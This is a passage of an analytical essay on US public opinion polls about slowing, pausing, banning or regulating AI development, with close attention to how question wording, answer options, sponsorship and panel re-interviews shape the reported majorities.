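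- In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach that manages potential risks, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The other 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to work slowly on AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs come later. The other 23% preferred speed, even at the price of mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

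The three results are close to one another and to the 80% in Gallup's survey who preferred rules to speed. Fox News put "go slow" in its headline, but the option that most voters chose was about care and risk. A developer could satisfy many of these voters without delaying its models by using a larger staff to test them thoroughly.

The question that Axios reported ties slowness to getting things right and speed to mistakes, so the 77% probably overstates support for slowness by itself. The question is also about how companies should work and doesn't mention the current pace of AI development. AURN News nevertheless reported the same result, from a survey of 2,123 adults, under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025).

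Two older surveys suggest that polls find less support for slowing AI development when people can choose to keep the current pace. In a survey by the firm Public First, 33% wanted to slow development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, offered no middle position, and 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing while 35% agreed with a message against it. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected American polls on AI, lists both surveys. AI was much weaker when they were done, so their levels of support may be out of date.

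Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run their models, is about as common as the view that AI is moving too fast. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the country, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the second YouGov poll, 60% opposed building them in their own community and 24% supported it.

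Opposition to new data centres is a poor measure of how many people want AI development slowed, because people also object to them for local reasons such as noise. It could still help bring about a slowdown, since halting construction would slow AI development more surely than many of the measures that pollsters describe as slowing it.

### Support for a pause

A poll question about a pause needs to say what would end the pause, because different conditions make for very different policies. Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about temporarily pausing the development of AI that does better than people at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, including 36% strongly, while 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Among those who took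 a side, 80% were in favour.

Verasight did not tell respondents which regulations would be strong enough to end a pause, so the pause could last a few weeks if Congress quickly passed a modest law, or decades if Congress passed no such law. The pause would cover only systems better than humans at most tasks, so it would not affect today's chatbots. People who think such systems are far away would give up little by supporting it.

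Verasight introduced the proposal as something "some experts" had suggested and did not mention experts who disagreed, which probably raised support somewhat. But support was 67%, 51 points higher than opposition, and the wording is unlikely to explain all of that lead.

FLI commissioned a survey with a stricter condition. Its pollster, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two thirds supported an "immediate pause until safety is proven". Developers would have to prove safety, and a new law alone would not end the pause. The pause would become permanent if nobody could prove that a very capable system is safe, or if experts could not agree on what counts as proof. Support was still about the same as for Verasight's pause, which suggests that many people respond to the idea of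 stopping for safety and pay less attention to what would end the pause.

FLI's respondents rated several approaches separately. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so well over a third of adults must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Developers cannot do both at once, but these people may want a pause now and careful development later. Some may also have endorsed every option that sounded cautious.

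People who know little about AI seem to have been especially ready to agree with the options they were shown. The 15% of respondents with the lowest scores on a quiz about what AI can already do ranked the immediate pause second among the approaches, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some of them must have understood one of these options in an unusual way or agreed with whatever they read.

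A majority supported the pause, but a larger majority was content to let development continue under rules. Among all respondents, the pause was less popular than three other approaches: heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. It reached the top three among women, people without a college degree, people with household incomes below $50,000, and people who had never used AI tools.

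FLI is a campaign group, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the descriptions that respondents read were fairly balanced. Respondents were told that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. They were also told that many researchers think AI could go from human expert level to far beyond it within months or even weeks, which probably alarmed some of them.

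Bryson Gillette's margin of error of ±2.2 points is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, with no adjustment for weighting. The real uncertainty is larger, but not large enough to put a majority of almost two thirds in doubt.

Both surveys ran about a year before September 2026, when the companies themselves called for a slowdown, so support for a pause may have risen or fallen since. Neither question distinguished between a pause required by law and one a company adopts voluntarily.

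### Support for a ban

FLI's survey also offers the clearest measure of support for a permanent ban, because people could say "never" or set a condition for the same technology. The survey described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, including improving their own abilities. Among adults, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would allow development only after developers had confirmed that they could control the technology and make it safe. Together, the two groups made up 64% of adults.

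Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% were in between. For AI at the level of human experts, 56% chose "never" or the safety condition, 22% were in between, and 17% accepted normal or fast development.

In a single sample, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause and only 30% opposed superhuman AI forever, so at least a third must have supported the pause without wanting a permanent ban. A headline such as "most Americans want to stop AI" would therefore be wrong about roughly half of the pause's supporters.

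The 30% and CBS News' finding that very few people want to stop AI completely can both be true, because superhuman AI is only one part of AI. A person can oppose building a machine that outwits every human and still want better tools for diagnosing cancer. CBS News also interviewed its respondents a year later, and they had not just read a description of superhuman systems. The AI Policy Institute's questions that pair a "ban" with other policies measure support for a pause, because the ban is temporary.

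One reason to want a permanent ban is a belief that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In its second poll, YouGov asked people whether they agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. This is a version of a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued for stopping its development, but YouGov did not attribute it to him. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. In the ABC News poll, 33% said that the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction, which is a weaker claim because a high risk is not a certainty.

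Support for a ban is thus about as common as the fear of extinction, but the figures come from different samples, so the same people may not hold both views. FLI's respondents also had other objections. In its survey, 65% said the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of potential extinction.

People can also want a ban without expecting one. Among FLI's respondents, 67% thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, and 23% thought that the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. The most common expectation was development with minimal safeguards. Some of the support for regulated development may therefore come from people who would rather have no superhuman AI at all but expect a ban to fail.

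### The fears and hopes behind the answers

The ABC News poll used Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, and asked about five possible consequences of the growth of AI. Of the respondents, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would be eliminated, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% that economic inequality would increase and 33% that humans would go extinct.

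Hacking, the most common fear on the list, is close to a catastrophic risk, although respondents may have been thinking of ordinary break-ins rather than attacks that cause mass harm. The share who saw a high risk of extinction was the lowest, but it is large for an event that would kill everyone. It was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. The parties differed more on inequality, which worried 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking.

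In the CBS News poll, most people worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people will use the models to harm others. A slowdown or a pause would address the first worry by giving researchers time to learn how to control the models. It would do less to prevent the harm that people can already cause with existing models.

People are less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, but respondents split 50% to 49% on whether it is good for them personally. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier.

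FLI's respondents were more hopeful when the survey named specific benefits. Among them, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 75% said the same of better access to education and healthcare. A majority also called each listed risk a good reason not to develop it. These answers help explain why so many people choose slower or conditional development when a survey offers it, because they expect benefits they don't want to give up but don't trust that the benefits will come safely at the current speed.

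AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting American workers. Most gave it to minimising environmental harm and to growing the economy, about half to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with other countries like China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but Republicans put more weight on the economy and competition, and Democrats on the environment.

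President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is competition with China. How many people seem to accept it depends on how pollsters ask. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought an American lead important, but the question did not ask them to give up anything for it. When AP-NORC asked people to rate competition alongside other goals, slightly under half called it extremely or very important. When Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between staying ahead and careful or safe development, only 20% and 23% respectively chose staying ahead.

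Most Americans therefore seem to want the United States to lead, and most of those who do would put safety first. But none of these questions asked about the United States slowing down while China does not, which is what opponents of a slowdown warn about. Some of the 55% who called a slowdown a good thing may have assumed that everyone would slow down.

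## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Small changes in wording usually move AI poll results by a few points, but changing the options respondents choose from can move them by more than 40. The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 10 and 11, 2026 is useful for studying both effects because the same 1,007 likely voters answered 25 questions about AI, and the institute published the full text of each question.

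### A ban with 63% support, or 21%

The institute described three policies. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research showed they were safe.

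Respondents compared the policies in pairs. They preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8% and guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation.

Neither the small change in the ban's wording nor its position can explain the drop in support. The text was almost the same both times, ending with "these systems would be safe" in one pair and "these more powerful models would be safe" in the other. The ban came second when paired with no regulation and first when paired with guardrails. Survey respondents tend to favour the first option, so the order should have helped the ban against guardrails, where it did badly.

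The three results are consistent because they fit a single ranking of guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. At least 42% of the sample (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails, as anyone with that ranking would. The results would have been inconsistent if, for example, respondents had preferred no regulation to guardrails.

If people answer consistently, anyone whose first choice is the ban should pick it in both pairs, so the ban can be the first choice of at most 21%. Likewise, having no regulation can be the first choice of at most 8%. Most of the 63% would accept a ban only to avoid having no rules at all.

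The AI Policy Institute found a similar shift on data centres. When the alternative was data centres without any AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep new ones out of their community. The share was 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, which 47% chose. The prohibition was worded identically in both questions. The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen them for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

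The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but the published text of the three pairs contains none. The guardrails option lists the dangers it would address, while the no-regulation option lists no benefits, such as faster innovation or an advantage over China. If an opponent of regulation had written that option, it would sound more attractive, and the 78% to 8% gap would probably narrow.

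### Three runs of the same design

The institute first used these pairs in January 2025, in a poll of 1,228 people for the newsletter Transformer (AI Policy Institute, *AIPI Toplines*, 2025). It asked the questions again in January 2026, polling 2,830 likely voters (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026). In the table, the figure in brackets is the winning option's share among people who made a choice.

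| Pair, with the winner first | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards v. no regulation | 73% to 7% (91%) | 81% to 8% (91%) | 78% to 8% (91%) |
| Mandatory standards v. ban | 58% to 20% (74%) | 64% to 22% (74%) | 66% to 21% (76%) |
| Ban v. no regulation | 48% to 18% (73%) | 62% to 20% (76%) | 63% to 17% (79%) |

The 2025 version described stricter mandatory standards, under which companies could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified it. The 2026 version only required companies to put safety measures in place. Yet among people who made a choice, the share who preferred mandatory standards hardly changed. Perhaps respondents react to the general idea of compulsory safety and pay little attention to how the government would enforce it. The comparison is imperfect, because the later samples consisted of likely voters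 and the 2025 version of the ban covered "larger" rather than "more powerful" systems.

The raw percentages rose after 2025 mainly because fewer people were unsure. When asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 34% could not decide in January 2025, compared with 19% in June 2026.

A summary of the first run also left out important details of the question. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it proceed unchecked. The option covered only systems larger than existing ones, and only temporarily. It drew 48%, less than a majority. The article also did not mention that the same respondents preferred safety mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%.

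### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question", reporting a range of 59% to 78% across eight "framings". Five of the questions are forced choices, and the other three ask whether respondents support or oppose one proposal.

| Question, June 2026 | For oversight | Against | Not sure | For, among those with a view |
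|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Bill that requires safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
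| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| National security tests by government experts | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |

The rows differ in proposal as well as wording, so a gap between two of them may reflect a real difference in opinion. For example, someone can want compulsory tests and still prefer that companies write the standards.

The gap between the 71% for the testing bill and the 59% for tests by government experts is probably of this kind. In both questions, critics argued that the policy would slow AI development and give the government too much influence. But companies would run the tests themselves under the bill, and government experts would run them in the other question. The bill had 72% support in both parties, while testing by government experts had 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats, who have less confidence in the Trump administration.

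The AI Policy Institute says in its methodology that it used split-sample experiments for some of its framings. In these, a random half of the sample gets one version of a question and the other half gets another, so any difference larger than chance must come from the wording. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that at least seven of the eight questions went to the whole sample. Six of them are consecutive in the published order, so people's early answers may have influenced their later ones. For example, someone who has just supported a formal review will probably not oppose a required one a minute later. Separate samples might have shown larger differences.

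Results also change between surveys when the wording stays the same. The AI Policy Institute asked about export controls in identical words in January and June 2026, and support rose from 50% to 64%. Support for the testing bill fell from 76% to 71%, and support for cybersecurity requirements rose from 68% to 70%. Events or a different mix of volunteers may have caused the jump on export controls. A 14-point gap between two polls with different wording therefore doesn't prove that the wording caused it.

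### Agreeing with a statement

The highest figures in the June survey came from three statements that respondents could agree or disagree with:

- There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems (86% agreed, 6% disagreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed (84% to 7%).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% to 8%).

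Acquiescence probably raised these numbers, because people without an opinion find it easier to agree than to think of an objection. None of the statements mentioned a cost, which probably also made it easier to agree.

The AI Policy Institute's data cannot show how large the effect of acquiescence was. To measure it, a pollster would have to give half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. Without acquiescence, about 8% should agree with that, since 8% disagreed with the original. If 25% agreed, the difference would show how many people agree with whatever they read. The institute asked no opposite statements. Its three items also differ in content from the rest of the survey, and an off switch may simply be more popular than a government review.

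Academic surveys often include a reversed item. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development with three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two favoured slowing, and one opposed government regulation that slows development. The researchers reversed the score of that last statement, so that 6 became 2, and averaged the three. Someone who answers 6 to everything then scores (6 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, which is closer to the neutral 4 than to 6. The study's scale for bans has no reversed item, so the same person would score 6 and look like a firm supporter of a ban.

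The June survey suggests that people often agree with a statement without wanting the policy it implies. The statement about AI smarter than humans describes much the same policy as the institute's ban, since both would stop companies from building stronger systems until these were safe or under control. But 82% agreed with the statement and 21% chose the ban over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed with the statement without choosing the ban. Many of them may have thought guardrails would provide the control they wanted.

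In the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, the difference was largest among voters under 35. Of these, 77% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control, but after reading arguments from both sides, only 44% supported a formal safety review and 35% opposed it. The group contained 215 people, so its margin of error is roughly 9 points. Even so, the results provide little evidence that most young voters back every form of oversight.

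Arguments alone seem to matter less. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked people about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers, and 68% were in favour and 9% against. When the next question gave the arguments for and against, 64% were in favour and 15% against. The same people answered both questions, which may have kept their answers close together.

### Room for "not sure", and for a middle answer

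In June 2026, Verasight found 89% support for independent review in a poll that offered no "not sure" answer. The AI Policy Institute found 71% support for its testing bill, with 16% unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the institute's figure to 85% and narrows the gap from 18 points to 4.

That calculation assumes that unsure people would divide like everyone else if they had to choose. Even if all of them had supported the bill, support would have been 87%. So at least a small part of the gap must come from something other than the missing "not sure" option, such as differences between the proposals, the critics' argument in the institute's question or the different samples.

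A middle option can change a result far more than that. In January 2026, 52% of respondents told the AI Policy Institute that states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations, and 33% said they should not. In June, the institute added a third option, allowing states to regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. Half the respondents chose it, while support for unconditional state regulation fell to 20% and opposition to any state regulation fell to 16%.

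The AI Policy Institute added the 50% who chose the middle answer in June to the 20% and concluded that 70% want states to keep some authority. But people in that 50% may expect state rules to end once Congress acts. An opponent of state laws could add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% want Congress to have final authority. Both sums are correct, but neither shows what respondents think should happen to state laws after a federal one passes.

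### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute says its core mission is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. That is a reason to compare its results with those of sponsors with different goals.

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university centre, found that 77% of Democrats and 72% of independents think the government has done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% of all adults.
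- Fox News conducted most of its May 2026 poll through live telephone interviews, in which bogus online volunteers are not a problem. Its headline was that voters rank safeguards ahead of innovation.
- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens. Support for guardrails was higher than the share who thought it important for America to lead China in technology.
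- America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people how quickly they wanted AI development to go, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. The project calls this a 14% increase. If it means percentage points, the share was 19% at first.

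The New Majority poll is the most useful of these for judging the effect of sponsorship, because it put the strongest argument against regulation right before the question. Some of those who changed their answer may have done so because they could tell what answer the pollster wanted. Even after that argument, two thirds did not choose maximum speed. Gallup's finding that 80% favored keeping safety rules also came from a survey whose sponsor worries about losing the race with China.

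Sponsors with opposing goals have found the same side ahead, but they asked different questions, so nobody can say how many points a sponsor adds. The AI Policy Institute's influence shows most clearly in its choice of answer options and in its summaries. For instance, it offered respondents an unattractive version of no regulation, and its report calls a temporary prohibition an "outright ban".

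An older poll by the institute had a similar slant. TIME reported in 2024 that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option also included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. People who care most about national security had a reason to pick either option, but only the careful one mentioned an enemy.

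### An experiment with randomised proposals

Varying the words at random is the best way to separate the effect of each one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited them, including 2,012 in the United States, from its online panels in December 2025.

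Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

- its purpose, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

A computer assigned the features at random, and respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because every feature appears equally often alongside every other, its effect can be read from how often people choose the proposals that contain it:

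M(feature) = average of Y over all proposals with that feature

where Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not. A feature that makes no difference has an M of 50%.

The M for safety was 12 points higher than the M for innovation, so proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%. The 56% understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and the choice couldn't show such a preference. In the other 57%, the proposal for safety must have won about 60% of the time, since 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% is about 56%.

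That is a clear preference, but weaker than in ordinary polls, where 73% to 80% choose care over speed. It is weaker partly because respondents had two other features to consider, and partly because both purposes were described neutrally and at similar length, whereas polls often pair speed with mistakes or careless companies. Inattention also contributed, as 44% of the American respondents failed a demanding attention check. But when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed it, the preferences became only slightly stronger.

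The other two features, government versus firms and international versus national rules, each produced a gap about a quarter the size of the safety gap. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

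The experiment also found an effect of order. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap nearly as large as the one between safety and innovation. This did not distort the results on safety, because each purpose appeared equally often in both places. An ordinary poll with a fixed order does not balance out this effect. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the second option won all ten forced choices between two approaches to AI or data centres. If respondents saw the options in the published order, the usual bias toward the first option would have worked against the winners.

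Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about bioweapons or loss of control, so their result is good evidence that people lean towards safety without being pushed by the wording. But their proposals had no stated costs, so the result does not show how much people would give up for safety.

Changing the name of the technology seems to have little effect on people's answers. In an early experiment by the research centre GovAI, some respondents read that "AI" should be carefully managed, and others read "robots" or "AI and robots". A regression analysis found that the choice of term did not change the responses.

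### Safety at the price of losing to China

Most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would hand that lead to China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, though most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Swartz gives no percentages for these majorities, so they may be narrow.

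In the AI Policy Institute's polls, support tends to be lower when the argument against a policy mentions China. In June 2026, 55% supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them after reading that China might go on developing AI without restrictions. In January, 58% supported and 23% opposed a bill to reduce liability for companies that test voluntarily, when the argument against it was that China could get ahead. By comparison, 76% supported and 10% opposed the testing bill in the same survey, when the argument against it was about innovation and government control. International agreements and liability rules may be less popular in themselves, so the argument about China may not explain the whole difference.

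The share of people reported as thinking an American lead in AI is important also depends on how the pollster groups the answers. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) covers a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, which asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It shows that 22% answered "extremely important", 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all". Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) emphasises the 43% in the top two groups. Adding the "somewhat" group brings the total to 77%, close to the 79% who called an American lead important in Gallup's 2025 survey.

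RAND asked nearly the same question on a scale from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) treats the 72% who answered 6 or higher as a "resounding yes". A 6 is one step above the middle of the scale, so many of these people might have chosen "somewhat important" in Pew's survey. Pew and RAND may have measured much the same opinion but used different cutoffs.

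Pew's results also complicate the choice between safety and the lead. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure. A warning that regulation could end America's lead means little to people who believe China already has it, and they may either worry about falling further behind or see less to lose. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans called the lead extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

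These trade-offs concern the country and its companies. Respondents were not asked to accept more expensive products, lower pay or a less capable chatbot for themselves, and people may be less willing to give up their own money.

### Which results hold up

Counting every unsure respondent as an opponent still leaves a majority for oversight on all eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions, although the lowest result becomes 59% to 41%. The preference for some compulsory safeguard over none therefore holds up, and it appears across several sponsors, in random samples and when the question mentions China. The ranking of mandatory standards above a temporary ban, and of that ban above no regulation, also holds up.

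Among voters under 35, however, the formal review and the testing bill both have more opposition than support if unsure answers are counted as opposition. Even among all voters, support for a pause or a ban depends on the alternatives offered in the question, so a figure such as 63% for a ban is meaningful only alongside its alternative.

Agreement of more than 80% with an isolated statement suggests that few people object to the idea, but it does not show that 80% would choose the policy over a reasonable alternative. The same caution applies to the share who think American leadership is important, which can be 43% or 77% in a single survey.

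## Have these opinions lasted, and do people hold them strongly?

When pollsters have repeated a question about regulating AI, the majority for more regulation has held or grown, but each series covers less than a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that the share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Part of the rise came from a drop in undecided respondents, and among those who gave an answer, the share rose from 82% to 85%. Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025. Neither question names a safeguard or a danger, so both measure a general wish for more government action.

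Voters already leaned heavily towards caution in July 2023, three years before the AI incidents of 2026 and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, so those events did not create the preference, though they may have strengthened it. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that in the AI Policy Institute's first poll that month, 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. The poll also found 56% support for a federal agency to regulate AI. These results can't be compared directly with those from September 2026, because the pollsters used different questions and samples. In the later polls, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing (Reuters/Ipsos), and 74% supported a federal agency (Harvard CAPS/Harris).

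### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, mentioning "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do. But the change in wording does not explain the rise, because the next survey, in December 2022, used the current wording and found 38%.

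Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI models have become far more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results by age.

| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
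|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, partly because it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

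In Gallup's series with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Someone who saw only the first three years would have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI. Among people under 30, the share fell from 30% to 27% in 2024 and then rose to 47%.

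Support for rules does not seem to depend on pessimism about AI. In Gallup's other survey, 80% preferred safety rules to faster development in spring 2025, the year when the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good was at its lowest in the Bentley series.

Fear of job losses has grown faster than demand for regulation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in eleven months, from 56% to 70%, while the share dissatisfied with regulation rose five points. Pew also found an increase, from 64% to 71% in two years, as did Gallup, from 73% to 79% in one. Some of the new demand for regulation may therefore come from people who want protection for workers and have no view on testing models for bioweapons risks.

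### Stable totals and changing people

A poll's total can stay stable while people change their minds in opposite directions. Suppose a pollster asks the same 1,000 people in spring and again in summer whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. In spring, 650 say "too little". By summer, 120 of them have changed their answer and 150 other people have switched to "too little", bringing the total to 680.

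| | "Too little" in summer | Another answer in summer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too little" in spring | 530 | 120 | 650 |
| Another answer in spring | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The total moved by 3 points, but 270 people, or 27%, changed their answer. Two polls of different people would show only the totals, 65% and 68%, which could result from anywhere between 30 and 670 people changing their answer. To find out how many did, a pollster has to ask the same people again.

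The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and re-interviewed 1,241 of them (93%) in June and July. In the full samples, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who said "too much" stayed at 8%. Among the 1,241 people in both waves, "too little" rose 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1). The rise could therefore be due to chance, and there is no sign of a decline.

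Annenberg did not publish how many people changed their answer about regulation. It did publish correlations between the two waves for four other questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's first answers predict their second ones perfectly, and 0 that they do not help predict them. The correlations ranged from 0.55, on new data centres in the respondent's area, to 0.66, on how often people use AI.

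The confidence interval makes a rough estimate possible for regulation too. Give each person a score of +1 for taking up "too little", −1 for dropping it and 0 for neither. The average score is the 3.4-point gain, and the variance of the scores is

variance = share who changed − (average score)²

The interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the average, so the standard error is 3.7 / 1.96, or about 1.9 points. With n = 1,241 people and the survey's design effect D = 1.67,

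variance = n × (standard error)² / D = 1,241 × 0.0189² / 1.67 ≈ 0.265

This implies that about 27% of respondents changed their answer, with roughly 15% switching to "too little" and 12% switching away from it, much as in the invented panel. The estimate relies on the uncertain assumption that weighting reduces precision as much for changes as for the survey as a whole. If it reduces precision less for changes, more people changed. But the same method implies a correlation of about 0.5 for opposition to local data centres, close to the published 0.55, so the assumption seems reasonable.

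On these figures, about four in five of those who said "too little" in spring said it again in summer, but most of the 8% who said "too much" in spring changed their answer. So very few people may firmly want less regulation.

### Are these real opinions?

If a quarter of people change their answer within four months, some of them may never have had an opinion. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many survey answers come from people with no opinion on the question. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people gradually change their minds, answers four years apart should be less similar than answers two years apart. On the question where the pattern was clearest, about the role of government and private business in housing and electric power, they were no less similar. Converse inferred that the public consisted of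 a group with fixed opinions and a larger group who had none and chose an answer almost at random each time.

Under his model, if people without an opinion in the invented panel answer as if tossing a fair coin, half of them change their answer between waves. The 270 people who changed would then be half of 540 people without an opinion. About 270 of those 540 would say "too little" in spring. The other 380 people who say it would come from the 460 with a real opinion, who would favour more regulation by 380 to 80. Random answers pull a lopsided result towards 50%, so the poll would understate the majority among people with a real opinion.

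But people without an opinion may prefer the answer that sounds responsible. If they choose "too little" three times out of four, it would take 720 of them to produce the 270 people who changed their answer, and 540 of those 720 would be among the 650 who said "too little" in spring. Only 110 of the 280 people with an opinion would then think the government does too little. Both versions give the same totals and the same number of changed answers, so Annenberg's panel cannot show which is closer to the truth.

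In Annenberg's first wave, people who expected AI to have a worse impact on the country were more likely to answer "too little" on regulation. The share rose from 43% among those who expected a very positive impact to 83% among those who expected a very negative one, with 47%, 57% and 79% in the three groups in between. If people had answered at random, the share would have been about the same in every group, so a large part of the public must have views on regulation that fit their view of AI.

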